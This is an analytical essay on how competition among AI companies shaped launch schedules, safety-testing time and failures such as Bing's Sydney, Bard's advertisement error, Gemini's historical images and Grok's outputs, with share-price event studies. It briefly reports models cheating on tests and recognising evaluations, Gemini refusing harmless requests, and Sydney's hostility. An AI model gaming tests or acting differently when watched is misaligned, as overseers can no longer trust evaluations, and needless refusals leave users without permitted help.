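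Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, offers a theoretical reason why launches might cluster. In Qi's model, a company's product improves the longer it waits to release, but the first to release takes a larger share of the market. In an example where the first company gets 70 percent, a company with no rival develops its product for 2.4 units of time. Two rivals release at the same time, after only 0.38 units, because each risks the other releasing first if it waits.

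As confirmation, Qi points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Qi says the releases came within six days, but the dates in the paper run from 12 to 24 November. At the release rate for models in the top quarter, about five releases in the 138 weeks that Zhang and colleagues studied would be followed by three more within 12 days by chance. At the rate for the top tenth, the expected number is less than 0.2, so the cluster is remarkable only if all four models are in the top tenth. Companies may also release models together for reasons other than fear of a rival, such as getting the same new chips at the same time or wanting to launch before the holidays.

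A release that follows a rival's by a week mostly shows when a company chose to announce a model that was nearly ready. The time between one company's releases is more relevant to testing. In Segreto's *The Release Clock*, Anthropic's average gap falls from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in part of 2026, while OpenAI's falls from 103 to 52 to 35. The larger number of companies explains part of the industry's faster pace, but not the shorter gaps within each company. A company that releases a major model every month can spend six months testing each one only if it tests several at once, or tests small changes to a model it already knows well.

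GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* studies why some models reached Europe late, using a still larger set of dates from 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over eight years. None of this research has compared a company's internal schedule before and after a rival's announcement, so reports such as The Verge's are still the best evidence that a particular date moved.

### Motives at Microsoft and xAI

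In an internal email seen by the Times, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things the company could fix later. He argued that when the industry turns to a new kind of technology, the first company with a product wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks."

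Schillace sent the email in March 2023, a month after Bing's launch, so it can't have influenced the February date, though people often quote it to explain the launch. It also doesn't mention any particular test. It does show that a senior person at Microsoft believed being first would bring a large reward, even if later events suggest the reward was smaller than he thought. It also shows how such a belief changes the treatment of faults, because fixing a fault before launch looks like a waste of time if a few weeks decide the market and the company can fix it later.

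Microsoft also had less to lose in search than Google did. Michigan Public (2023) put Google's share of the search market at about 90 percent when Nadella announced that a race was starting. Microsoft's hurry looks more like an attempt to take business from Google than a defence against it. It also began before ChatGPT existed, when Nadella told every product team in the summer of 2022 to adopt the new technology.

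Microsoft broke up its Ethics and Society team, once one of its largest ethics groups, over the same period. In October 2022 it moved most of the members elsewhere in the business. The few who remained met daily with the Bing team, which was racing to launch. Microsoft laid off those remaining members in mid-March 2023. Crampton replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. ChatGPT can't have caused the October reorganisation because it came out the following month. If competition played a part, the competitor was Google, but cost or a preference for spreading ethics work among product teams could explain the reorganisation equally well.

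Musk's drive to make Grok more popular is better documented. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, he was constantly at xAI's offices after leaving his government post in May 2025, and sometimes slept there. He championed a new measure, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking with the chatbot. Managers advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer, and employees regularly worked through nights and weekends. Musk was annoyed that Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, and claimed that the major players were colluding against it.

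xAI responded partly by changing what Grok would do. It released Ani, an animated companion whose hidden instructions told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". The company had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer, someone who worked on the image generator had heard that it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people.

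xAI was competing for users, but the reporting describes no rival whose launch set the date for image editing in December. The biggest AI companies had typically placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people, so xAI was trying to attract users by allowing what its main competitors refused, not by matching a feature they already offered. A company can do that without shortening any tests if it lowers the pass mark and accepts results that it would once have treated as failures.

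### How long the tests took

Most of the published figures on test length concern OpenAI. The usual starting point is GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. But Bing preview users were already talking to an early version in February, five weeks before OpenAI launched the model under its own name. People now cite GPT-4 as an example of careful testing, yet it was also the model behind one of the best-known rushed launches, and OpenAI's six months of testing didn't protect the users of a partner that released its product sooner.

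OpenAI's next well-documented case is GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The company had recently adopted a "preparedness" protocol, a set of tests for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply it. In a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the protocol to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company sent invitations to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from employees.

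A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had held rehearsals in the preceding weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior executives in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams and promised more time in future.

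Both sides agree about the week, so we can be confident of it. They also agree that employees expected the model to pass. They disagree about whether the tests could still have changed the decision. The fallback plan suggests that they could, since OpenAI could have responded to a bad result by launching a weaker product on the same date. But OpenAI had told its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that the group would have limited time to study them, which makes even a complete set of tests less useful.

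It is less clear that a rival caused OpenAI to shorten its tests. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google announces the conference date well in advance, so the timing was probably not a coincidence. But nobody quoted in the article said that OpenAI's leaders chose the date because of Google.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests. Some of those testing a new model, o3, had less than a week, according to Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*. One tester blamed competition, saying that because there was more demand for the model, "they want it out faster", and called the hurry reckless. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety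 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names the rivals as Google, Meta and xAI.

GPT-4's whole testing period lasted six months, while "less than a week" was the time that some people had with o3. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that testing time fell by more than 95 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks with o3 and a related model, which is still short but several times as long as the figure in the headlines. It warned that more thorough work would probably reveal more abilities or signs of risk.

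Other companies also give outside testers very little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, which says that customers reward safety. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

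| Model | Release | Reported testing time | Whose time it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | The whole testing period |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some testers |
| o3 | April 2025 | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute |
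| Several models | 2026 | Days instead of weeks in some cases | Some outside testers |

The table shows a clear downward trend, but much of it depends on a single early figure. Nobody has followed the same kind of test at the same company from year to year. Outside testers may also have less time while the company's own staff have more. A fair comparison would need each group's start and finish dates and a list of what it tested.

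It would also have to record which version each group tested. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o3, a copy saved before the model was finished. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was "bad practice", and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final product. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, likewise says that outside groups tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the final one. Starting with an early version can give testers more time, but if the company then changes the model, some of their results no longer apply to what the public receives.

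### Can automation make up for lost time?

A test that took months in 2022 may take much less time now. If a person needs 20 minutes to hold and grade one conversation with a chatbot, a thousand conversations take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A program that runs 100 conversations at once, and needs two minutes for each, finishes the thousand in 20 minutes. If a company has automated its tests this way, it may test as much as before, or more, on a shorter schedule.

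Automated testing would have helped with some of the faults described here. Sydney's hostility tended to appear in long conversations, and a program can run thousands of them overnight. But somebody has to think of including them. Microsoft's testers mostly held shorter conversations, and an automated version of the same plan would have missed the fault too.

Running the tests is also only part of the work. In a hypothetical 26-week programme, people might spend six weeks designing tests, 14 running them, and six studying the results, fixing faults and testing again. If automation cut the running time to one day, the programme would still take just over 12 weeks. To finish in one week, the company would have to prepare most of it in advance, as OpenAI partly did for GPT-4o, or leave something out. Preparation works well for familiar dangers, but less well when a new model can do something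 that nobody planned to test.

Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about outside evaluators. With more than 20 working days, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, correct mistakes in their methods and run the tests again. With only a few days, they mostly have to use what they already have. With extra time, evaluators may also find that an alarming result was wrong, so a longer test doesn't always count against the company. But the company has to assign staff to help the evaluators, and it may have to delay its launch.

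Limited access to a model can restrict testing as much as a short schedule does. According to Axios, outside researchers often share one connection to a model with other testers and soon reach a cap on its use. If a group needs 200,000 answers and the cap allows 10,000 a day, the work takes 20 days. Automation makes time more important here, because a fast program reaches the cap and then has to wait. A company could solve this problem by raising the cap, without delaying its launch.

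Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Neither faster nor longer testing fully solves this problem, because evaluators learn little about ordinary use from even a million automated conversations if the model treats them as a test. Chan also said that companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator who needs another month may therefore hesitate to insist on it.

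Automation probably explains some of the fall in testing time, but it can't explain all of it. An OpenAI representative described the GPT-4o schedule as "not the best way to do it", a criticism that would make little sense if the schedule was short only because testing had become more efficient. Some of the people who complained in 2025 and 2026 were testers, who knew what their tools could do in a week.

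### Test length in the four cases

We know much less about the four launches. Microsoft dates its first red-teaming of GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022, about five months before Bing's preview, but it hasn't said how long the second team spent attacking Bing itself. Bard's outside testers had the 43 days between its announcement and its public release. Google employees also tried it, but we know only that they did so shortly before the release. We don't know how long either company tested an earlier, comparable product, so we can't calculate how much testing it cut. Microsoft's reported change of date could have removed two or three weeks of testing, if the company would have used that time to test.

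Google has not said how long it tested Gemini's pictures of people, and xAI has not said how long it tested Grok before either of its failures. Anyone who says these companies shortened their tests is inferring it from the failures.

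## Would the failures have happened without a race?

A launch's failure or success doesn't by itself show how much the company tested, because a product can work despite reduced testing and a serious fault can go unnoticed through a year of tests. If competition caused a failure by reducing testing, a company with more time would have found and fixed the fault. We would also expect companies with close rivals to fail more often than companies without them.

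We can't learn how often companies fail from these four launches, because people picked them as examples after they had gone wrong. Almost every major chatbot launched since 2023 has had a rival. Suppose 90 percent of launches have a rival, and having one makes no difference to the chance of failure. If we pick four failed launches at random, there is still a 66 percent chance that all four had a rival. To learn whether competition matters, we also need to look at launches that failed without a close rival and launches that went well despite having one.

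### Launches with and without a close rival

A close rival here means another company with a comparable product that is already public or about to be.

| | Public failure | No comparable scandal |
|---|---|---|
| **Close rival** | Bing chat; Bard's advertisement; Gemini's pictures of people; Grok | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Bard's opening to the public, all in March 2023 |
| **No close rival** | Microsoft's Tay (2016); Meta's Galactica (November 2022), though its team wanted to beat OpenAI | Microsoft's XiaoIce in China (2014 to 2016) |

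Nobody drew these cases at random, so the number in each cell means nothing. They only help us see which combinations are possible.

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and took it down within a day because it was posting offensive messages. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the launch as an attempt to find out whether a chatbot that had done well in China would appeal to a very different culture. The company had built filters and run user studies, and it had stress-tested Tay, in its words, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Testers with that aim are unlikely to behave like people who want a chatbot to say something vile, and some users coordinated an attack on a weakness Microsoft had overlooked. The company may have tested Tay for long enough but for the wrong problems.

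The Chinese chatbot was XiaoIce, which Santa Clara University describes as similar to Tay. It had about 40 million users by the time Tay failed. Microsoft mentioned no competitor when explaining either product, so competition is a poor explanation for why only Tay failed within a day. Tay's users are a more likely explanation, since Tay copied deliberately offensive posts from people on Twitter, as Mollman (2023) recalled in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*.

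It is harder to tell whether Galactica would have failed without a race. Meta trained Galactica, a language model for science, on data including 48 million papers. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing but false scientific text, some of it offensive. ChatGPT wasn't released until two weeks later. Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica project, said that language models weren't a priority for Meta at the time.

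Even so, his team was in a hurry. "We didn't want to be second; we wanted to be first," Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. The team had about eight people and was comparing itself with OpenAI, which he thought had perhaps 200. They knew a demonstration might be premature but expected it to bring in users' prompts quickly and help them catch up. He now thinks they probably took much more risk than they should have. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2023), Taylor said the team was overstretched and had released the demonstration "without checks".

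Galactica is therefore only partly an example of a failure without a race. No executive was demanding a launch to match a competitor's product, but the people who built Galactica feared being beaten and took more risk because of it, which is what "race dynamics" means. If we move Galactica to the top row, Tay is the only failure left in the bottom row.

Galactica also shows how much a launch's failure can depend on public expectations and trust. ChatGPT invented facts too, but it had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica invented things less often than other models, but that people had expected a finished product. Taylor doubts that a better model would have helped, because many people still distrusted Meta over the 2016 election. He does admit that the team made things worse by raising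 the model's "temperature" for the demonstration, so that it picked less likely words more often. This made the text read better but the citations less accurate.

Anthropic is the best-known example of a company that waited. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). TIME reported that Amodei was worried about what such a powerful system might do and also wanted to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after he decided to hold Claude back. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. On a podcast in 2026, Amodei said that once the arms race had "kicked off", Anthropic could release its model. He thought the delay had probably given the world a few more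 months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reported.

Claude's release caused no scandal like Sydney's. Anthropic had been working with the model for most of a year, so the case fits the view that more testing prevents failures. But Claude also attracted much less attention than Bing, and fewer people were trying to provoke it. Competition affected the release date even at this unusually cautious company, because OpenAI's launch removed one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting. So a company can evidently launch in response to a rival without releasing a model that isn't ready.

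OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google opened Bard to the public in March, the same month Claude was released. Both companies were competing hard, but neither chatbot's behaviour caused an outcry on the scale of Sydney. Bard had embarrassed Google with a factual error in an advertisement in February, and it was still getting facts wrong in March. It therefore belongs in both cells of the top row.

Meta's Llama doesn't fit either cell well. Meta released this language model on 24 February 2023 and, after its experience with Galactica, gave access only to researchers who filled in a form. The model's answers caused no scandal, but a week later someone posted a link to the whole model on the message board 4chan. The launch counts as quiet if we judge it by the model's answers, but not if we judge it by Meta's control over the model.

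Fair examples of companies that had no close rival and no scandal are the hardest to find. A company under little pressure may decide not to launch at all, as Google did with Meena and Anthropic did with Claude in 2022, and an unreleased chatbot can't fail in public. The table therefore leaves out some of the best evidence that companies are more careful without a rival. Launches that had a rival and no scandal are easy to find but hard to count, because they include many small updates that nobody wrote about.

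These cases still show that a company can fail publicly without a race, as Microsoft did with Tay, and can launch during one without a scandal, as three companies did in March 2023. But competition could make failures more likely, and to judge whether it does, we have to look at what went wrong in each case.

### Bing: the wrong conversations

Sydney appeared mostly in long conversations, and Microsoft's testers had mostly held short ones. Within days of the first reports, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its reply) per session and 50 per day. It said only about 1 percent of chats had contained 50 or more messages.

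Testers could easily have covered chats that long, rare as they sound. Even if the figure counts messages from both sides, those chats ran to about 25 questions, well past the 15 at which Microsoft said the trouble began. If testers had held 300 conversations with the same mix of lengths as the public's, there would have been a 95 percent chance that at least one was that long. Microsoft needed real users to learn how long people would talk, but it had already been testing with some in India for more than a year, as it confirmed to Al-Sibai in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*.

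Microsoft had made a similar mistake with Tay, which, unlike Bing, had no close rival. In a podcast released on 10 February 2023, four days before Roose's long conversation with Sydney, Kevin Scott said that Tay had taught the company to get serious about AI safety and ethics. According to Mollman, he also said that because of that experience, Microsoft's teams knew what they had to do to launch OpenAI's technology "with confidence". Yet with both chatbots, Microsoft's testers failed to behave like the users who later caused trouble, and a longer schedule wouldn't automatically have corrected that.

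Microsoft may also have skipped a stage of training. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum discussion from February 2023, the writer Gwern guessed that Bing was running a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this process, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more like the ones they preferred. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT this way, but Gwern argued that Microsoft couldn't have done the same for Bing in the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and had probably trained it on sample dialogues instead, which is quicker.

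Microsoft's later confirmation showed that Gwern was right about the model, but not how the company had trained it. Gwern's theory about the training fits OpenAI's reported advice to train the model further. It would also help explain why OpenAI could release the finished GPT-4 in March without another Sydney. If the theory is correct, rushing had already made the model worse before the final tests began, and extra testing would have helped only if Microsoft had then retrained it.

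Gwern gave two reasons to doubt that the ten weeks alone were to blame. Nadella had seen the model in the summer of 2022, so Microsoft may have had about six months. OpenAI may also have kept its training data and methods from Microsoft. If so, distrust between the two partners was part of the problem.

Gwern also noted that Bing could search the web, so when users asked about Sydney, it could find reports of its own strangest replies and add them to the conversation. This may have led to more strange replies. The effect would have been hard to reproduce in laboratory tests before the launch, because the many news stories and posts about Sydney didn't exist yet.

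A user in India had reported Sydney's behaviour before ChatGPT came out, so hurry explains the launch better than it explains the behaviour. Poor test design probably mattered about as much as hurry. Microsoft could very likely have found the fault before February, but it's much less certain that another month of the same tests would have revealed it.

### Bard: an unchecked claim

Google published one of Bard's answers in an advertisement, apparently without anyone checking whether it was true. Longer testing of Bard would have made little difference, because Google already knew that language models invent facts. OpenAI had said when it launched ChatGPT that this problem was "challenging" to fix. Testers could have measured how often Bard was wrong, but someone would still have had to check the sentence in the advertisement.

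Microsoft's event was a day away, so haste may explain why nobody caught the mistake in Google's ad. But companies with no deadline also publish ads with mistakes, and Google has not said how it produced the ad.

Competition had a clearer effect on the reaction. ChatGPT was making the same kind of mistake, and millions of people enjoyed using it anyway. Bard's error mattered more because people were comparing Google with Microsoft that week, and Mollman wrote that the error added to the impression that Google was losing ground. In a quieter month, the same advertisement might have caused only minor embarrassment within Google.

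The Bard error is poor evidence that competition led Google to cut testing. A simple check would almost certainly have prevented the error, but we can only guess how much the rush had to do with the missing check.

### Gemini: a correction without exceptions

Google had tuned Gemini to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. It had also tuned the model to show a range of people, but made no exception for historical subjects. Raghavan said the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

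Tests for the old problems wouldn't have revealed the false historical pictures. If a tester asks for a person walking a dog and gets a range of people, the feature has done what Google wanted. To find the fault, a tester also has to ask for people whose appearance is historically documented, such as America's Founding Fathers. A few dozen such requests would probably have exposed the fault, which users found within three weeks. But Raghavan says the refusals developed over time, so a test early in the work might have found nothing wrong.

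Google's leaders blamed inadequate testing more openly than leaders at the other companies did. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told developers in March 2024 that the company had got image generation wrong, mostly because it hadn't tested thoroughly enough. Pichai promised employees "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public. Raghavan said that Google would test the feature extensively before switching it back on.

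Such admissions deserve a good deal of weight, especially Brin's, since he could more easily have blamed an unpredictable technology. But longer testing is not necessarily more thorough. Google could have spent another two months testing requests for pictures of people with dogs and still missed the problem.

Google could almost certainly have caught the historical pictures before the launch, so the limits of testing explain little of this failure. The reason Google didn't run the right tests is much less clear. It was still trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and a team in a hurry is less likely to think of exceptions. But if the anonymous former employee was right that the image team didn't have to work with Google's fairness specialists, the team could have missed the same tests without being rushed. We have too little evidence to choose between these explanations, and both may be true.

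### Grok in July 2025: new instructions for a live chatbot

Grok began posting antisemitic remarks after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. It was already answering people on X by then, so xAI hadn't moved a launch date forward.

In *Grok 4*, Willison (2025) first suspected the published instruction about "politically incorrect" claims, and another that told Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. In its post-mortem, xAI instead blamed unpublished instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Either way, somebody at xAI had deliberately made Grok more willing to offend people.

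Willison also quoted Ian Bicking, who doubted that new instructions fully explained the failure. Bicking said that a small change of instructions doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis, and concluded that xAI took a much looser approach to safety. This conflicts with xAI's statement that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying language model. Running the same instructions on other companies' models would help test Bicking's argument. If those models behaved acceptably, the instructions would have triggered a problem that xAI had left in Grok during training, long before that weekend.

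xAI could have checked the change quickly. It had plenty of real posts from X to use as test questions, and an afternoon with a few hundred of them would probably have turned up something alarming. Since a company can do this in an afternoon, a shortage of time is a weak excuse for not doing it.

Musk's attitude to guardrails, the restrictions that stop a chatbot from producing harmful material, is a better explanation. He has long campaigned against "woke" AI and what he regards as censorship. Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* cites someone with knowledge of xAI, who said that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok and had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". The remarks come from a January 2026 article about sexual images, so they are only indirect evidence about the previous July, but they are consistent with what xAI told Grok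 to do that month.

Musk wanted fewer restrictions on Grok, and xAI loosened them on a live system without adequate checks. That decision explains most of the failure, and we can be fairly confident of this because xAI identified the instructions in its own account. This doesn't mean Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and xAI apologised when it did. Competition may have made a provocative chatbot more commercially attractive, and staff may have been busy with the launch of Grok 4 the next day, but neither would have forced xAI to write those instructions.

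### Grok's image editing: a fault in plain sight

Testing had even less to do with the sexualised images that Grok produced the following winter. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 randomly selected images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images that contained people, 53 percent showed them in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis. xAI didn't need months of red-teaming to notice something that common, and users had been complaining about similar requests since June.

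According to Gold, staff also raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk. At a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, he was "really unhappy" about the restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. If these accounts are right, Musk, who had the most power over Grok, knew about the objections and still wanted fewer limits.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can build guardrails that detect a child in a picture and make the system more cautious. But these guardrails slow down replies, use more computing power and sometimes block innocent requests. A company trying to win users from ChatGPT has a reason to avoid all three, so xAI's commercial interests and Musk's dislike of restrictions both favored fewer guardrails.

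Rivalry therefore probably contributed more to this failure than to the one in July, by giving xAI a reason to allow the images rather than by leaving it too little time to find out about them. OpenAI and Google also wanted users but kept stricter limits on editing pictures of real people, so we can be confident that xAI had a choice. Only people close to Musk could say how far xAI would have loosened the limits if Grok had already been the most popular chatbot.

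## What the failures cost

xAI risked fines and lawsuits by letting users make pictures that OpenAI and Google refused to produce, but it also stood to gain users. A company has a reason to repeat such a choice if it gained more than it lost. The losses could include a lower share price, fewer users, cancelled contracts, legal penalties and staff leaving.

### Alphabet's share price

The best-known loss is the fall in the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 8 February 2023, the day Reuters reported the error in Bard's advertisement. The shares had closed at $107.64 the day before. They opened at $102.05, fell as low as $98.04 and closed at $99.37, down 7.68 percent, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). That afternoon, Bove linked the loss to Bard's mistake in *A robot's $100 billion error* (2023).

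The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, also fell that day, by about 1.1 percent. Alphabet's shares lost about another 4 percent on 9 February. They returned to their earlier price in early April, about two months after the error.

The second fall came on Monday 26 February 2024, four days after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Alphabet's shares lost about 4.4 percent, or roughly $80 billion in market value, while the S&P 500 slipped about 0.4 percent. Alphabet's shares were back above their price before the fall by 18 March, after news that Apple was discussing using Gemini in iPhones. The scandal evidently hadn't stopped Apple, one of the most valuable customers Google could hope for, from considering Gemini.

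To separate a company's own news from the movement of the market, economists use an event study. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula for the part of a day's change that the market doesn't explain, called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − α − β*R*ₘ

Here *R* is the change in the company's share price and *R*ₘ is the change in the market. β measures how strongly the company's shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual daily change when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from about a year of earlier prices.

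Suppose α was zero and β was 1.1 for Alphabet. These values are guesses, but plausible for a large technology company. The market's 1.1 percent fall on 8 February 2023 would then have lowered Alphabet's shares by 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.2 percent. The other 6.5 percentage points of Alphabet's fall, worth about $84 billion, would have been specific to Alphabet or its industry.

| | Bard, 8 February 2023 | Gemini, 26 February 2024 |
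|---|---|---|
| Fall in Alphabet's shares | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Abnormal fall, if β is 1.1 | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| Value of the abnormal fall | About $84 billion | About $70 billion |
| Time to recover | About two months | Three weeks |

The result depends partly on which index represents the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that bad news about one company can raise the price of a competitor, which distorts any index that includes the competitor. Microsoft's shares rose by about 3 percent during the day on 8 February. If Microsoft made up a tenth of the index, that rise would add about 0.3 percentage points to the index's return and make Alphabet's own fall look slightly worse than it was.

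### Did investors punish carelessness or lateness?

An event study can estimate how much value a company lost on a given day, but it can't identify which of that day's news caused the loss. On 8 February investors learned about the telescope error and watched Google's presentation in Paris, which didn't explain how or when Google would add Bard to its search engine. By then Microsoft was already letting people use the new Bing.

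Analysts who spoke to Coulter and Bensinger mentioned both problems. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson called the wrong answer an embarrassing result of rushing, but also said Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on bringing AI into search. King Lip, whose firm owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft would become a formidable competitor in Google's main business. He thought the fears might be overblown because Bing was still far behind.

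If investors were mainly afraid of Microsoft, Alphabet's shares fell because Google was late, and an executive who understood the fall that way would try to launch the next product sooner. The shares had also risen by more than 4 percent on 7 February, so some of the next day's fall may have been a correction. Nobody can divide the $84 billion precisely between these causes, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to poor testing.

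Investors punished Google for lagging later that year. In October 2023, Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 6 percent after it reported its slowest cloud growth in more than two years, according to *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race* (Meyer, 2023). That drop is close to the abnormal fall after Bard's error. On the same day, Microsoft reported that its cloud revenue had grown by 29 percent, helped by demand for its AI features, and its shares rose by as much as 6 percent in late trading. A chief executive who compared Alphabet's two falls would have little reason to think that investors wanted slower launches.

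We can't use share prices to measure the other companies' penalties. Investors had no obvious reaction to Sydney that we could separate from their enthusiasm for Microsoft's AI products, and xAI was private, so it had no daily share price.

### Research on AI failures and investors

The fall in Alphabet's share price after Bard's error was unusual as well as ambiguous. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of language-model products, classifies each failure by its most serious consequence for the company that deployed the system. That consequence was damage to reputation in almost 90 percent of cases. In about a fifth of those, the consequences were severe, and the company often took the system offline. Financial loss was the main consequence in only two cases, and the loss from Bard's error was by far the larger.

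*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies' share prices fell more than those of large ones. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, then privacy, then fairness.

Investors weren't ranking these failures by how badly they hurt people. If the same order applies to chatbots, a false claim about a telescope would lower a company's share price more than sexualised pictures of strangers would. Investors might reasonably think that customers avoid an inaccurate product, while the people in the pictures were never customers. Song and colleagues also found that more recent failures had larger effects, so the penalty may be growing.

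*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term abnormal loss, 21.04 percent, after AI incidents at five American financial firms. A loss on that scale would have cost Alphabet more than $270 billion in February 2023, but we shouldn't apply the average to Google or Microsoft, because one extreme loss can dominate an average of five. If four of the firms had lost 1 percent each and the fifth had lost everything, the average would still have been about 21 percent.

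Investors can also penalise a company before anything goes wrong, by paying less for shares they consider risky. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compared American firms' share prices around the release of ChatGPT, using environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well each firm managed social risks such as leaks of private data. Over about two weeks, firms with low ratings did about 4 percentage points worse than firms with high ones, after allowing for how much each might gain from AI. The gap was wider among firms more exposed to AI. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts didn't explain it, but insurance against a sharp fall in the poorly rated firms' shares became more expensive.

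Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies to study firms that use AI rather than develop it. Their results therefore show that investors can take AI's social risks seriously, but not that they do so for Google or Microsoft. The penalty also let investors profit by buying the cheaper shares. Among firms highly exposed to AI, a portfolio that bet on the poorly rated ones and against the well-rated ones gained about 55 percent over 2023 and 2024.

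In their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, companies reveal a little about the costs they expect. They must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved before and after each one. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Only 1 percent of incidents led a company to add anything specific about the incident to its description of the risk, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

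Whether the filings covered a risk depended heavily on who stood to lose from it. They disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Most filings showed no sign of the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. They measured what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them, so some companies may have lost money without mentioning it.

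### Users and downloads

Sydney's failures drove few people away from Bing. Microsoft said in March 2023, a month after the launch, that the search engine had passed 100 million daily users and that about a third of those trying the preview were new to Bing. But launching first won Microsoft few users from Google. StatCounter, which estimates search traffic, put Bing's worldwide share at about 3 percent before the launch and 3.4 percent at the end of 2023.

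Gemini also grew after its scandal. Google reported 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025 and 650 million that October. We don't know how many users the app would have had if its pictures of people had worked from the start. Google improved its models several times and promoted Gemini in products that billions of people already used, and the resulting growth could easily hide the loss of some users annoyed in February 2024.

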